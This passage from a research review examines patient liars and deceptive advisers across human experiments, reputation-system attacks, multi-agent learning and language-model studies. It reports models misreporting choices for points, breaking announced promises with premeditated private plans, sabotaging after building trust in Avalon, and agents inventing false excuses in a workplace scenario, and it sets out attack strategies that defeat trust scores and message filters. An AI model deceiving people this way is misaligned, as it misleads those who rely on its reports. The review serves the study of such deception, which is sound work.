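In the main sessions, 100 of the 500 pairings were with a machine and about 112 were with a person who told the truth for four rounds and then lied in the fifth. In equilibrium, these liars cannot outnumber the machines. Advisees reached the fifth round without having seen a lie in 212 pairings, and the fifth message was false in slightly more than half of them. On average, these advisees put the chance of a lie at about 29 per cent, hardly different from their estimate in the fourth round.

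Among advisees whose adviser had a clean record, 57 per cent never became more cautious from one round to the next, even in the fifth. Another 24 per cent relied on the adviser more and more until the fifth round, when they became wary. The wary group had an expected score of 695 points over the first five rounds, compared with 615 for the first group. Ettinger and Jehiel conclude that about a quarter of both advisers and advisees reasoned strategically and the rest reasoned coarsely, as in their theory of advisees who know only averages.

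They also varied the rules:

| Version | Advisers who waited and then lied | Equilibrium prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 28 per cent | 14 per cent |
| One adviser in ten is a machine | 25 per cent | 7.5 per cent |
| Fifth round counts ten times as much | 19 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Advisees know the advisers' payoffs | 19 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Game ends after the fifth round | 5 per cent | 14 per cent |

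Under equilibrium theory, the tactic should become more common when the fifth round is more important. It became less common, although the third row appears to support the theory. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that the higher stake drew attention to the round and made advisees more careful.

The paper concedes that neither theory explains the shortest version of the game, in which advisers seemed to lie or tell the truth at random. One possible reason is that this version had no quota of true messages. In the longer game, an adviser had to send about ten true messages anyway, so he may have thought he lost less by sending four of them at the start.

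Experience helped advisees more than a warning did. Participants played the twenty-round game five times with new partners. In the last two games of the main version, 30 per cent of those who had already met a patient liar became wary in the fifth round, compared with 3 per cent of the others. Knowing the advisers' payoffs didn't protect beginners. Patient liars still earned clearly more than other advisers in the first two games, but lost that advantage from the third game on. The participants who learned had been deceived at least once, so this kind of learning offers little protection to someone who faces only one critical decision.

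### Competing to be the trusted adviser

An adviser may want influence for its own sake, in which case he must consider his rival as much as the truth. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) studied a game in which a client chooses between two advisers before each bet on whether black or white will win. Both advisers see the same uncertain evidence, and the client hears both recommendations.

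In their model, the client gives each adviser a weight and hires the one with the higher weight. After each bet, she multiplies each weight by the square of the probability that the adviser gave to the winning colour, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and black has a 40 per cent chance of winning given the evidence. The favoured adviser gives black a probability of 4/9, which is close to the truth, and the other says black is certain to win. If black wins, the first weight becomes 0.8 × (4/9)² = 0.158 and the second stays at 0.2 × 1² = 0.2. After rescaling, the second adviser has a weight of 0.56, so the client hires him next. If white wins, his weight falls to 0, but he loses little because the client was already ignoring him.

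An adviser's best strategy is therefore to stay close to the evidence when hired and to contradict the rival boldly when ignored. Kurvers and colleagues tested a milder version on 802 people in seven preregistered experiments. Both advisers were computer programs, shown as cartoon figures. One always reported the evidence honestly. The other did the same, except when the client was ignoring it and the evidence was weak. It then recommended the opposite colour with medium confidence.

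Over twenty rounds, clients increasingly chose the dishonest adviser, although its recommendations were never more likely to be right. Groups also came to favor this adviser, whether they voted anonymously or talked until they agreed. An article on the study in ThePrint suggests this happened because people tend to think that an adviser who alone predicted an outcome knew something the others didn't, even if the prediction was just lucky.

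These clients lost nothing by switching, because the dishonest adviser told the truth whenever they hired it. The experiments show how lies can win trust, but not what happens when an adviser goes on to exploit that trust. They also don't show whether people would think of this strategy themselves. *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* reports an earlier experiment that gives partial evidence that they would. The 120 people who played the adviser overstated their confidence throughout, especially when the client was ignoring them. The evidence is partial because they exaggerated but did not deliberately contradict what they had seen.

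### Advice during a game of chess

In all these games, the advisee can only believe or disbelieve a message. In many real tasks, she has some skill of her own and can judge whether a suggestion makes sense. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) proposed using chess to study this. They were concerned with how people might safely use an oracle, their term for a superhuman AI system that can only answer questions.

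In a proposed experiment, a player would receive advice from a chess program far stronger than herself or her opponent. The program would be either friendly or hostile, and she would know only the probability of each. The experimenters would set the probability of a hostile adviser high enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it. To measure the advice's influence, they could have her choose a move before hearing it, then either keep that move or switch to a recommended one.

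A hostile adviser would expose itself by suggesting obviously bad moves, but too many good ones might leave the player strong enough to win alone. It needs moves that look sound and fail several turns later, so it has to understand both chess and how people judge a position. A friendly adviser can also have trouble persuading the player, because the best move sometimes looks strange and a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can.

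Miller and colleagues use a simpler game to show when good advice can prove that an adviser is friendly. A player opens two of many doors, with advice before each. One door hides a large prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. If friendly advisers are common enough, the player can follow the first recommendation and, if she finds the large prize, trust the second. A hostile adviser would never give away the large prize just to deny her the small one. This changes if the game also has a trap that goes off only if she opens it second. If the large prize is worth 10 and the trap loses her 100, a hostile adviser will give up the prize to earn her trust, so finding it no longer proves that the adviser is friendly.

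The paper contains no trials, but people tried something similar in informal games in 2023. Zane, who organised them, described the first in *Deception Chess*. Alex, a weak club player, faced a chess program that could usually beat him. Three stronger human players advised him in an online chat for two and a half hours. Zane was honest, while the other two, Aphyer and Adam, wanted Alex to lose.

Alex won the chess game but wrongly put a 70 per cent chance on Aphyer being the honest adviser. Aphyer had planned to build trust with good advice and betray Alex later. At move 21, Zane recommended an aggressive queen move. Aphyer made up a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex chose a safer move. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real, so Aphyer's main contribution was to save Alex from a possibly losing blunder. The opponent's position then collapsed before Aphyer could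 do serious damage. Near the end, Zane suggested giving up a positional advantage for a simple win, but Alex found this so suspicious that he refused.

Alex said he concentrated on judging the moves rather than the people, and found this much easier than thinking of good moves himself. The second game suggests that this approach requires enough skill and time. Max, who was new to chess, had three advisers who were all far stronger players than he was. Conor was honest, while Blake and Henri were deceptive. Short of time, Max followed Blake's suggestion to capture a rook, although Conor insisted it was a terrible mistake, and he lost. Max was already sure Blake was lying, but had not realised there were two liars. He had also been confused about chess notation, so he might have lost with honest advisers too.

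Zane organised only these two games, which ended in one win and one loss and had different players and opponents. They are examples of what can happen, and are not enough to estimate how often it does.

### Small stakes, strangers and announced rules

Participants in these experiments played for small sums. Those in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment earned about €15 on average, and advisers in Chung and Harbaugh's averaged about $22 plus a $5 show-up fee. If lying depends on what each side stands to gain or lose, as in Gneezy's game, these rates of lying may not carry over to decisions that put a career or a company at stake. Large stakes might tempt more advisers to lie, but they also give advisees more reason to check the advice.

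The players were also strangers, and most experimenters kept them anonymous and changed their partners. That removes the guilt of betraying a colleague and the fear of others finding out, so players may lie more often than people who work together. It also removes the loyalty that can stop someone from questioning a partner's advice. An adviser whom the experimenter pays to mislead may also see lying as part of the game.

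Perhaps the largest difference between these games and ordinary projects is that advisees knew from the rules that they might be deceived. In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, advisees knew how many advisers always told the truth, how often the others lied and which round mattered most, and they learned after each round whether the message had been true. Alex avoided risky positions because he knew that some of his advisers were lying. Someone who trusts a partner in an ordinary project may have none of this information, so a patient liar could succeed more often than in these games. However, the liar may not know when the decisive moment will come either. For example, Aphyer waited for a better chance to betray Alex, but the game ended before one came.

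## Simulations of reputation systems and learning agents

The people in these games decided for themselves whether to lie, whereas in a simulation the programmer decides how many advisers are hostile and what they are trying to achieve. Simulations can therefore show how much damage a rule for trusting advisers permits, but not how often real partners would cause it. Researchers can also use them to search for the most harmful behaviour possible under a rule, including strategies that few students would think of during an experiment.

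### Scoring advisers by counting

Online markets need a rule for trust that a computer can apply. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed one that several later systems share. It assumes that each adviser gives good advice with some fixed probability, which the advisee doesn't know. If every probability is equally plausible at first, then after *g* good recommendations and *b* bad ones, the chance that the next one is good is

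(*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2).

A newcomer scores 1/2, and an adviser with seven good recommendations and one bad one scores 8/10. The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes how plausible each probability is, given the adviser's record.

An adviser can exploit this score by behaving well first and badly later. After 98 good recommendations he scores 0.99, and his first lie lowers this only to 0.98. An advisee who follows anyone scoring at least 0.9 would act on 11 lies in a row before stopping. Because the score allows for honest mistakes, a single lie does not expose him as an enemy, as it would in Sobel's model.

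In a camouflage attack, an adviser gives honest advice until it is trusted, then starts to deceive. In an on-off attack, the adviser alternates between good and bad behaviour. *On-Off Attacks Mitigation against Trust Systems in Wireless Sensor Networks* describes how captured sensors can stay trusted while they misbehave.

Jøsang and Ismail recount a real case from eBay's early years, in which three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

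As one remedy, they suggest weighting each outcome by the value of the transaction. If a decision with 100 at stake has a weight of 1 and one with 1 at stake has a weight of 0.01, then 98 good recommendations on small decisions count as 0.98 of a good outcome, and the adviser scores 1.98/2.98, or 0.66. To score higher, he has to give good advice on decisions that matter. This helps only if the advisee can tell in advance how much each decision matters.

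### Discounting old evidence

An adviser's behaviour may change, so Jøsang and Ismail also give old evidence less weight by multiplying both counts by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new outcome. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) uses a similar rule with a factor of 0.9 in a simulated market of language models. The table applies that factor to the adviser with 98 good recommendations.

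| | No discounting | Factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the first lie | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Score after the first lie | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Lies needed to bring the score below 0.9 | 11 | 1 |
| Good recommendations needed to return to 0.9 after 20 lies | 90 | 36 |

With discounting, the advisee stops following the liar much sooner, but he also regains her trust much sooner.

Discounting also discards good evidence. With a factor of 0.9, the two counts cannot total more than 10, so even a perfect record scores at most 11/12. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, point out that this can make strong certainty impossible. They consider discounting a mistake if the adviser has a fixed probability of giving good advice, and potentially useful if he switches between hidden states. Its usefulness depends on how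 stable those states are, which the advisee may not know.

Under the discounted rule, an honest adviser who is right 95 per cent of the time spends more than half his time below the threshold of 0.9. A single mistake keeps his score below it for the next 15 rounds, even if he makes no others.

Some reputation systems treat good and bad behaviour differently. *Investigating the Influence of Special On–Off Attacks on Challenge-Based Collaborative Intrusion Detection* describes a system in which members earn a high reputation only through a long period of good behaviour and can lose it after a few bad actions. This makes repeated betrayal harder, but it can give an honest adviser who sometimes errs a lower score than a deceiver who has not yet lied. Suppose the weight of past good outcomes is multiplied by 0.9 each round and that of bad ones by 0.99. An honest adviser who errs one time in 20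 then settles at a score of about 0.64, while the deceiver scores 0.92. Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015), in *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, designed a scheme to distinguish temporary errors from disguised malice. But if a deceiver needs only one lie, such a scheme has no earlier bad behaviour to detect.

### The most harmful mixture of truth and lies

In *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016) concluded that camouflage, then the most studied attack of this kind, was far from the worst. This conclusion depends on how they measured harm.

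In their model, an adviser reports on one yes-or-no fact per round, such as whether a seller is reliable, and both answers are equally likely. With probability *p* the adviser is honest and always reports what he saw. Otherwise he is an attacker, who can choose whether to lie based on everything he has done so far. Wang and colleagues measure harm by how much information the advisee fails to get. A report that is certain to be true provides one bit, enough to settle a yes-or-no question. A report that is true with probability *x* provides

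1 + *x* log₂ *x* + (1 − *x*) log₂ (1 − *x*) bits.

This comes to 0.28 bits when *x* is 80 per cent, and zero when it is 50 per cent.

The worst attack depends on what the advisee learns afterwards. Wang and colleagues call an advisee blind if she never finds out whether a report was true, and aware if she always does. They call her general if she judges reports correctly only with some probability, for example because the reports are partly a matter of taste.

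An attacker gains nothing by building trust with a blind advisee, because she can't tell whether he has been truthful. If at least half of advisers are honest, he does the most harm by always lying. If fewer than half are honest, attackers can tell the truth just often enough to make reports right half the time, which gives her no information. The misaligned guides who lied five times in six did this.

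Constant lying works badly against an aware advisee. After one round she knows that the adviser is an attacker and can reverse whatever he says. A camouflaged attacker, who reports truthfully until he switches to lying, does her no more harm in total, because she can reverse every report that follows his first lie.

To do the most harm, the attacker has to be hard to predict. Five reports can be true or false in 32 different patterns. An honest adviser always produces the pattern in which all five are true, so the attacker chooses among the other 31 with equal probability. He therefore tells the truth in the first round with probability 15/31. If he has not yet lied, this probability falls to 7/15 in the second round, 3/7 in the third and 1/3 in the fourth, and he is certain to lie in the fifth. Once he has lied, each later report is equally likely to be true or false.

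Even this attack leaves the aware advisee with some information unless honest advisers are extremely rare. Attackers can make five reports worthless only if at most one adviser in 32 is honest, and each additional report halves that threshold.

The table uses these results to give the information lost, in bits, for five reports when 80 per cent of advisers are honest. The last column counts only the fifth report.

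| Attacker's plan | Blind advisee, all reports | Aware advisee, all reports | Aware advisee, fifth report only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth four times, then lie | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Lie every time | 3.61 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Unpredictable mixture | 2.40 | 1.71 | 0.25 |

Camouflage looks mild in the first two columns because Wang and colleagues weight every report equally. If only the fifth report matters, camouflage is the worst of the three plans for an aware advisee. Their result gives a rating website good reason to worry about erratic liars as well as patient ones, but patient liars can still do harm when one decision matters far more than the rest.

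The measure also assumes that the advisee knows the attackers' strategy, including when a camouflaged attacker will switch. Most of the advisees in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment did not become warier before the decisive round, so their losses would probably be higher than these figures.

Wang and colleagues searched numerically for the worst attacks on general users. When most advisers are honest and the user is poor at judging advice in hindsight, an attacker should begin by lying. When the user is better at this, the attacker should sometimes begin with the truth, but never more than half the time.

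### Agents that learn to mislead

These attackers followed plans designed by a researcher. Reinforcement learning agents instead start with more or less random behaviour and adjust it by trial and error to earn more reward. Researchers can therefore see whether misleading messages arise without anyone programming them. The messages are usually numbers or arbitrary symbols that gain meaning only through training.

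A deceiver needs messages that its partners already rely on, but agents with conflicting interests may never develop a shared language. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes a negotiation game in which self-interested agents coordinated only through their offers and did not use a separate channel for cheap talk. It reports similar failures to communicate in other games.

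Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a cooperative team. In one task, six simulated robots explored a map, and each earned a reward for entering a cell that no robot had visited. They learned to exchange useful messages with robots nearby. Blumenkamp and Prorok then replaced one robot with another that learned to maximise only its own reward, while the other five kept their existing behaviour. Finally, they let the team retrain.

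| Stage | Average reward of a team member | Reward of the self-interested robot |
|---|---|---|
| All six cooperate | 67 | n/a |
| Self-interested robot joins without messages | 59 | 46 |
| Self-interested robot joins with messages | 46 | 104 |
| Team retrains | 61 | 33 |

Being able to send messages raised the self-interested robot's reward by 128 per cent. In two other tasks, the gains were 229 and 112 per cent.

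To find out what the messages meant, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to take a cooperative robot's message and reconstruct what that robot had seen. When they applied this network to the self-interested robot's messages, it produced false maps. The other robots' estimates of which cells the team had covered also became wrong.

The robot gained from deception because all six robots were competing for a limited number of new cells, though the training did not reward deception itself. In a version where a barrier kept the robots from competing for the same cells, sending messages made no difference to the deceptive robot's reward.

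The large gains came from exploiting partners that had never met a deceiver and could not adapt to one. These gains are best read as an estimate of how much an advisee with no vigilance could lose. Once the team had retrained, the self-interested robot earned about half as much as a team member. Blumenkamp and Prorok left for future work the case in which both sides keep adapting.

### Hidden adversaries in a team

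Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, studied several rounds of such adaptation. Their adversary follows the same policy as a good teammate and changes only its messages. Its training rewards it for reducing the team's return but penalises messages that differ too much from the ones it would otherwise have sent.

In one task, three predators hunted six prey, and each catch required at least two predators. Random changes to the messages did little harm, but a trained adversary reduced the team's return by 40 per cent, or by 33 per cent in a version that penalised failed catches. Xue and colleagues then trained a filter that flagged suspicious messages and replaced them with its best reconstruction of the originals, which restored most of the lost return. When they froze the filter and let the adversary train against it, the return fell again, by about 30 and 20 per cent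 respectively in the two versions.

Training the filter against a growing collection of adversaries gave better results. On the predator task, it raised the expected return by 2 and 11 per cent compared with the ordinary method. But the filter learned from examples that the researchers had labelled as malicious or not, and an advisee with a new partner has no such labels.

An adversary can also mislead its teammates through its actions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, describe a battle in the video game *StarCraft II* in which a hostile unit on the team moved forward. Two damaged teammates pulled back as if it were coming to help, exposing a weaker teammate, which the enemy then destroyed.

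Those teammates had trained for the possibility of a traitor but did not update their beliefs about which unit it was. In Li and colleagues' method, each agent uses what it has seen so far to estimate whether each teammate is hostile. Across several kinds of attack, this improved results by an average of 25 per cent in *StarCraft II* and about 6 per cent in two simpler games.

They also prove that, given unlimited time, agents that update their beliefs do at least as well as agents that rely on the prior. The proof depends on those beliefs converging to the truth, which happens only if hostile and cooperative teammates behave differently. The teammates did behave differently in the experiments, because the adversary, unlike a patient deceiver, tried to reduce the team's reward throughout the episode.

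Ng and Shen tested a way to make betrayal harder without identifying the traitor. In their market, 18 language models trade goods, and a trader can take what the other side offers without delivering anything in return. If both sides delegate a trade to a neutral program, it can carry out both halves. Of the eight arrangements they compared, this mediation held up best as they added hostile traders. They then tried six versions of the hostile traders' instructions, and the most effective version reduced honest traders' gains by 13.3 per cent without collapsing the market. A mediator like this can ensure that both parties deliver their goods, but not that advice is true when only the adviser knows the facts.

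### Whether a message influences anyone

A message can be closely related to the facts, or to the sender's plans, without affecting the receiver. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained two agents on simple games whose payoffs changed at random every round. Both agents could send messages before choosing an action. One agent's messages came to predict its own next action, so it appeared to be announcing its plans.

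Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The receiver could no longer learn anything from the sender, yet the sender's original messages predicted its own actions about as well as before. On a measure where zero means no relationship, the smallest games scored 0.198 with scrambled messages and 0.202 without.

The relationship was a by-product of the agents' design. A single neural network produced both the action and the message. As it learned to choose actions, it came to represent situations by which action suited them, and the part that produced messages used the same representation. When the agents had separate networks for actions and messages, the relationship almost disappeared. The receiver had little use for the messages anyway, because it could see the payoffs and use them to predict the sender's action.

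They therefore distinguish positive signalling, in which messages depend on what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what the receiver does. To measure listening, they keep the situation fixed, substitute each possible message, and record how much the receiver's choice changes. In 89 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the largest, the receiver's choice hardly changed. Switching off the messages is a less reliable test, because a neural network may perform badly on unfamiliar blank input even if the messages were never useful.

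Blumenkamp and Prorok's results meet a stricter standard than evidence of signalling alone, because both the team's rewards and its estimates of the map changed when the self-interested robot could send messages.

The substitution test can still misclassify a careful advisee as not listening. If she considers a harmful recommendation and rejects it, she acts just as she would have without listening. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) counts such a rejection as listening, because she processed the message before disregarding it. To distinguish her from an advisee who isn't listening, an experimenter has to send good advice as well, which only the careful advisee will follow.

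## Experiments with language models as advisers

The agents in those simulations had to develop their signals through training. A language model can write persuasive advice from the start, so researchers can make it an adviser with a few lines of instructions. The meaning of the results depends heavily on those instructions. A model that deceives on request shows that it can deceive, but it shows an inclination to deceive only if it does so without being asked and when it could have been honest.

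### Stating the truth plus the bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the analyst in Crawford and Sobel's model and collected 39,569 messages. Each prompt gave the true value and the bias and asked for one short message. One version was neutral, one told the language model to maximise its own payoff, and one stressed honesty.

The models tended to name an exact number, the true value plus their bias, whereas a biased adviser in equilibrium is vague. If the best share to invest was 40 per cent and the bias was 12 points, the typical message was "0.52". At the smallest bias, 99.5 per cent of the numbers were within 0.002 of this sum. A third of the prompts at that bias had stressed honesty, so stressing it can hardly have made a difference.

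The table shows how much an advisee could learn from the messages. A score of 1 means she can tell which of 20 equal bands contains the true value, and 0 means she learns nothing. The table leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its replies.

| Bias | Score in equilibrium | Score observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
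| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.5 |

People in laboratory versions of the game also reveal more than equilibrium predicts.

This exaggeration gains the adviser nothing if the investor knows about it. She hears 52, subtracts 12 and invests 40. The adviser's loss is 0.12² = 0.0144, the same as if he had said 40 and she had believed him. An investor who takes the number at face value invests 52, which is what the adviser wants, so his loss is zero and hers is 0.0144. The adviser therefore does no worse by adding the bias when the investor has learned to subtract it, and does better when she hasn't.

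Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested only the first kind of advisee, using a statistical procedure that learned from each model's own messages how to recover the true value. Whether the messages were deceptive also depends on the advisee. By Sobel's definition, "0.52" deceives an investor who believes it, because "0.40" would have left her better informed, but it doesn't deceive one who subtracts the excess. The number may not even be a lie, since a bare "0.52" could be a recommendation instead of a claim about the facts.

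### Whether the models could have been vague

In another test, the prompt stated how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. Four models that reason at length before answering (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3) named a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The four models that do not reason this way almost never named a correct one.

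An error in the analysis at first hid this result. The program that played the advisee took the first number in each message and converted it to an action with a single formula. That worked for bare numbers like "0.52", but with the hint, some messages read "Interval 7" and others read "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]", so the program put 7 and 0.51 on the same scale. At the smallest bias, GPT-5.5 stated the seven equilibrium intervals to six decimal places in 80 per cent of its messages, yet the program found only two intervals and an information score of 0.17.

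Hasani Balyani and colleagues corrected this by decoding each type of message separately, which raised the score to 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. They also added a check that requires no estimation. It searches each message for an interval and compares that interval with the theoretical ones. The error did not affect the main finding about exaggeration, because the messages behind that finding were bare numbers.

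A model may name a correct interval without having worked it out, since the formula is standard and probably appears in training data. The control prompt called for two more intervals than any equilibrium allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated the true intervals instead in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages, and the other models did so in at most 2 per cent.

Vagueness would not have helped the adviser in this experiment, because with this advisee the adviser loses more by following the equilibrium strategy than by revealing everything. The hint increased the models' losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The experiment therefore can't show what the same models would do where vagueness helps the adviser.

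### Misreporting a choice

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 models play a game in which lying could earn them points. The model secretly chooses A or B and sends the other player a message before that player chooses. The model earns 20 points if the choices match, and the other player earns 20 if they differ. A model that has chosen A can therefore gain by announcing B, if the other player believes it and chooses A. The prompt told the model to earn as many points for itself as possible and did not mention deception.

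Every model misreported its choice under at least some conditions. To find out whether usefulness made a difference, Taylor and Bergen changed one feature of the game at a time and ran each version 144 times per model:

| Change to the game | Models that misreported significantly less often |
|---|---|
| Every outcome pays zero | 11 of 18 |
| The other player has already chosen | 11 of 18 |
| Both players do best by cooperating | 4 of 18 |
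| The prompt adds that lying is morally wrong | 8 of 18 |

The second row is the most informative because the payoffs stay the same and the only change is that the message can no longer influence anyone. With the moral reminder, GPT-4 Turbo never misreported, while Llama 3 70B still did so at a fairly high rate.

The cooperative version was a stag hunt like the one Aumann used to argue that promises to cooperate convey no information. Models showed the pattern he feared, announcing the cooperative choice and then making the safe one in 244 trials, and doing the reverse in only 66.

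Models that did better on tests of reasoning tended to adjust their honesty more to the situation, with correlations of roughly 0.55. Two models trained to reason also misreported far more than their ordinary counterparts. These are only correlations, and most of the models are now several generations old. There was also no real opponent, and Taylor and Bergen judged whether a lie was useful by assuming the other player would believe it.

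### Promises assigned and promises made

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, assigned public promises to nine models in six games and reported that the models broke them in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. They told each model what it had announced, for example that it would catch three fish from a shared lake, and then asked what it would actually do. Assigning the announcements gave every model the same opportunities to deviate.

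It also makes the headline figure hard to interpret. A player that ignores its own announcement and responds only to the others' announcements will depart from its assigned choice in exactly half of the scenarios in a two-option game and five-sixths of those in a six-option game. Three of the games had two options and three had six, so this player would average 66.7 per cent. GPT-5-mini scored exactly 66.7 per cent in groups of three, four and five players. The average across models was 10 points lower, so the announcements did make some models depart from them less often.

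GPT-5.1 rated 20,428 explanations that models gave when they broke a promise, on a scale from no mention of the announcement to open strategic reasoning about breaking it. For most models, the majority of explanations scored low. Shi and colleagues describe this as payoff optimisation without reflection. The same result would also be expected from a model that treats somebody else's promise as irrelevant.

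In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote their own promises. Groups of five players played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every player wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. Each player then saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of them.

The share of broken promises depended on the game as much as on the model. Across games, it ranged from 0 to 62 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, from 15 to 97 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 10 to 99 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. Where the rates were highest, more than 90 per cent of the broken promises were premeditated, meaning that the model's private plan already named a different action from the one it announced. The planning prompt may have encouraged this, because it had separate questions about what the model would do and what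 it would say. A written plan is also not a reliable record of what caused the later choice.

In the game that produced the most lies, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but a diner gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive dish, whatever the others order. GPT-5.2 announced one dish and ordered the other in at least 90 per cent of cases throughout the ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 did so every time in the first round, 6 per cent of the time in the second, and 12 to 28 per cent of the time after that.

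Broken promises did not always hurt anyone. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98 per cent of its promises when it played this game with copies of itself, but it announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so everyone earned nearly the full 3. A single Llama among four copies of GPT-5.2 tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it, and earned 0.82 a round while they earned 2.37.

When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both ordered the expensive dish every time, so they never cooperated. At first they announced the cheap one in about nine cases out of ten, but repetition made their announcements accurate, and by the fourth round they were announcing the expensive one. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, although their earnings stayed at 2.

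### Orders to deceive

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) reports a strategy of patiently building trust and then betraying it. Copies of GPT-5.1 played 188 games of Avalon, in which a minority of players are secretly on the evil side. The group sends small teams on missions, and an evil player on a team can let the mission succeed or make it fail. The good side needs three successful missions to win.

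Evil players can let early missions succeed so that the others keep choosing them. They did this in 9 of 12 five-player games when the model's reasoning effort was set to medium or high, and in 27 of 76 when it was set to low. In one game, an evil player let two missions succeed before sabotaging a third. Only 12 games used the higher settings, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

In one series, the same five players played 50 games together and kept notes on one another. Ellawela counted favourable words in these notes to measure each player's reputation after 20 games. Over the next 30 games, the two players with the best reputations got 150 places on approved teams, and the two with the worst got 103. But every player was the same model and the game assigned roles at random each time, so a player's good reputation was no evidence of which side it was on in a given game. For this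 reason, one player warned in game 35 that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

The evil players in Avalon were told to sabotage missions and deceive the good players. A common objection is that such an experiment shows only that a model can deceive, not that it is inclined to, because the rules and the prompt require the model to lie. That is true of Avalon, where the model's only real choice was when to betray the others.

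It applies less clearly to a prompt that says to maximise one's own points. Taylor and Bergen argue that their models show a propensity to misreport, since nobody told them to lie and they lied more when it was useful. However, a model could take an instruction to win a competitive game as permission to bluff, as in poker. Taylor and Bergen acknowledge that the models may have adopted a deceptive persona learned from descriptions of similar games. Their results are good evidence that some models will lie to pursue a goal they have been given, but weak evidence that the models would pick up such a goal by themselves.

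A model's ability to deceive can be all that matters if someone else supplies the motive. For example, an innkeeper who writes a guide's instructions needs only a guide that will follow them well. Avalon is a relevant test for that danger, and its results suggest that more reasoning may make a model better at choosing when to deceive. Evidence that a model is inclined to deceive matters for a different danger, an adviser that misleads people although neither its owner nor its user asked it to.

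### Misleading without an order or a score

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) removed both the order to deceive and the points. AI agents represent the members of a small company team and divide up the work in a chat channel. One of the two data scientists, Alice or Carol, must work with Bob, and the other gets a different task. Their private messages show that both refuse to work with him because he has harassed them, and neither wants this known. Each woman's agent receives only a broad instruction to handle the staffing and a rule against revealing what its employee has said in private. Another agent keeps asking for the real reason behind any preference.

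An agent can stay honest in this situation by refusing to explain, accepting the task with Bob, or breaking the confidence. Of 140 agents running on seven models with publicly available weights, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Of these, 41 made a false claim, for instance that Alice was well prepared for the other task, and 66 gave a true but irrelevant fact as their reason. The remaining 28 did not mislead anyone.

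Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 first acknowledged in their written reasoning that the claim was false, and 18 of those then explained the doubt away. Adding an instruction never to lie on Alice's behalf made no clear difference, with about 30% of agents making false claims either way.

The confidentiality rule, which prevents agents from giving the most natural honest answer, accounts for some of the deception but not most of it. When Taraz and colleagues ran the experiment without the rule, disclosure of the real reason rose from 29 to 71 per cent, but about 59 per cent of agents still misled the others, compared with 76 per cent with it.

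The deception rarely achieved much, because two agents were competing for one task. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with the work properly assigned.

A second version tested the motive more directly. Alice's agent could accept a movable appointment at four o'clock and then cite it as the reason she couldn't attend Bob's meeting. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in eight of ten runs. In a control version where Alice had no objection to Bob, the agents usually asked to move the appointment instead. The wish to avoid Bob therefore explains the excuse better than a mistaken belief that the appointment was fixed.

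This is better evidence that models are inclined to deceive than any of the games with points, although the researchers gave the models the private preference and arranged for the awkward questions. The results all come from variations of a single scenario, and some models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Taraz and colleagues do not treat their rates as estimates of how often the models deceive in general, and they cite other research in which models rarely schemed without prompting.

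### Why the results differ

At first sight, models that reveal almost everything about a number and models that mislead in most negotiations seem to contradict each other. The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Goal in the prompt | What the message was about | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasani Balyani and colleagues | An action above the advisee's best one | A number | One | Typically the truth plus the bias |
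| Taylor and Bergen | Own points | A choice between two options | One | False up to about half the time |
| Shi and colleagues, assigned promises | Own payoff | An action, chosen by the experimenters | One | 57 per cent broken |
| Shi and colleagues, own promises | Own payoff | A planned action | Ten | 0 to 99 per cent broken |
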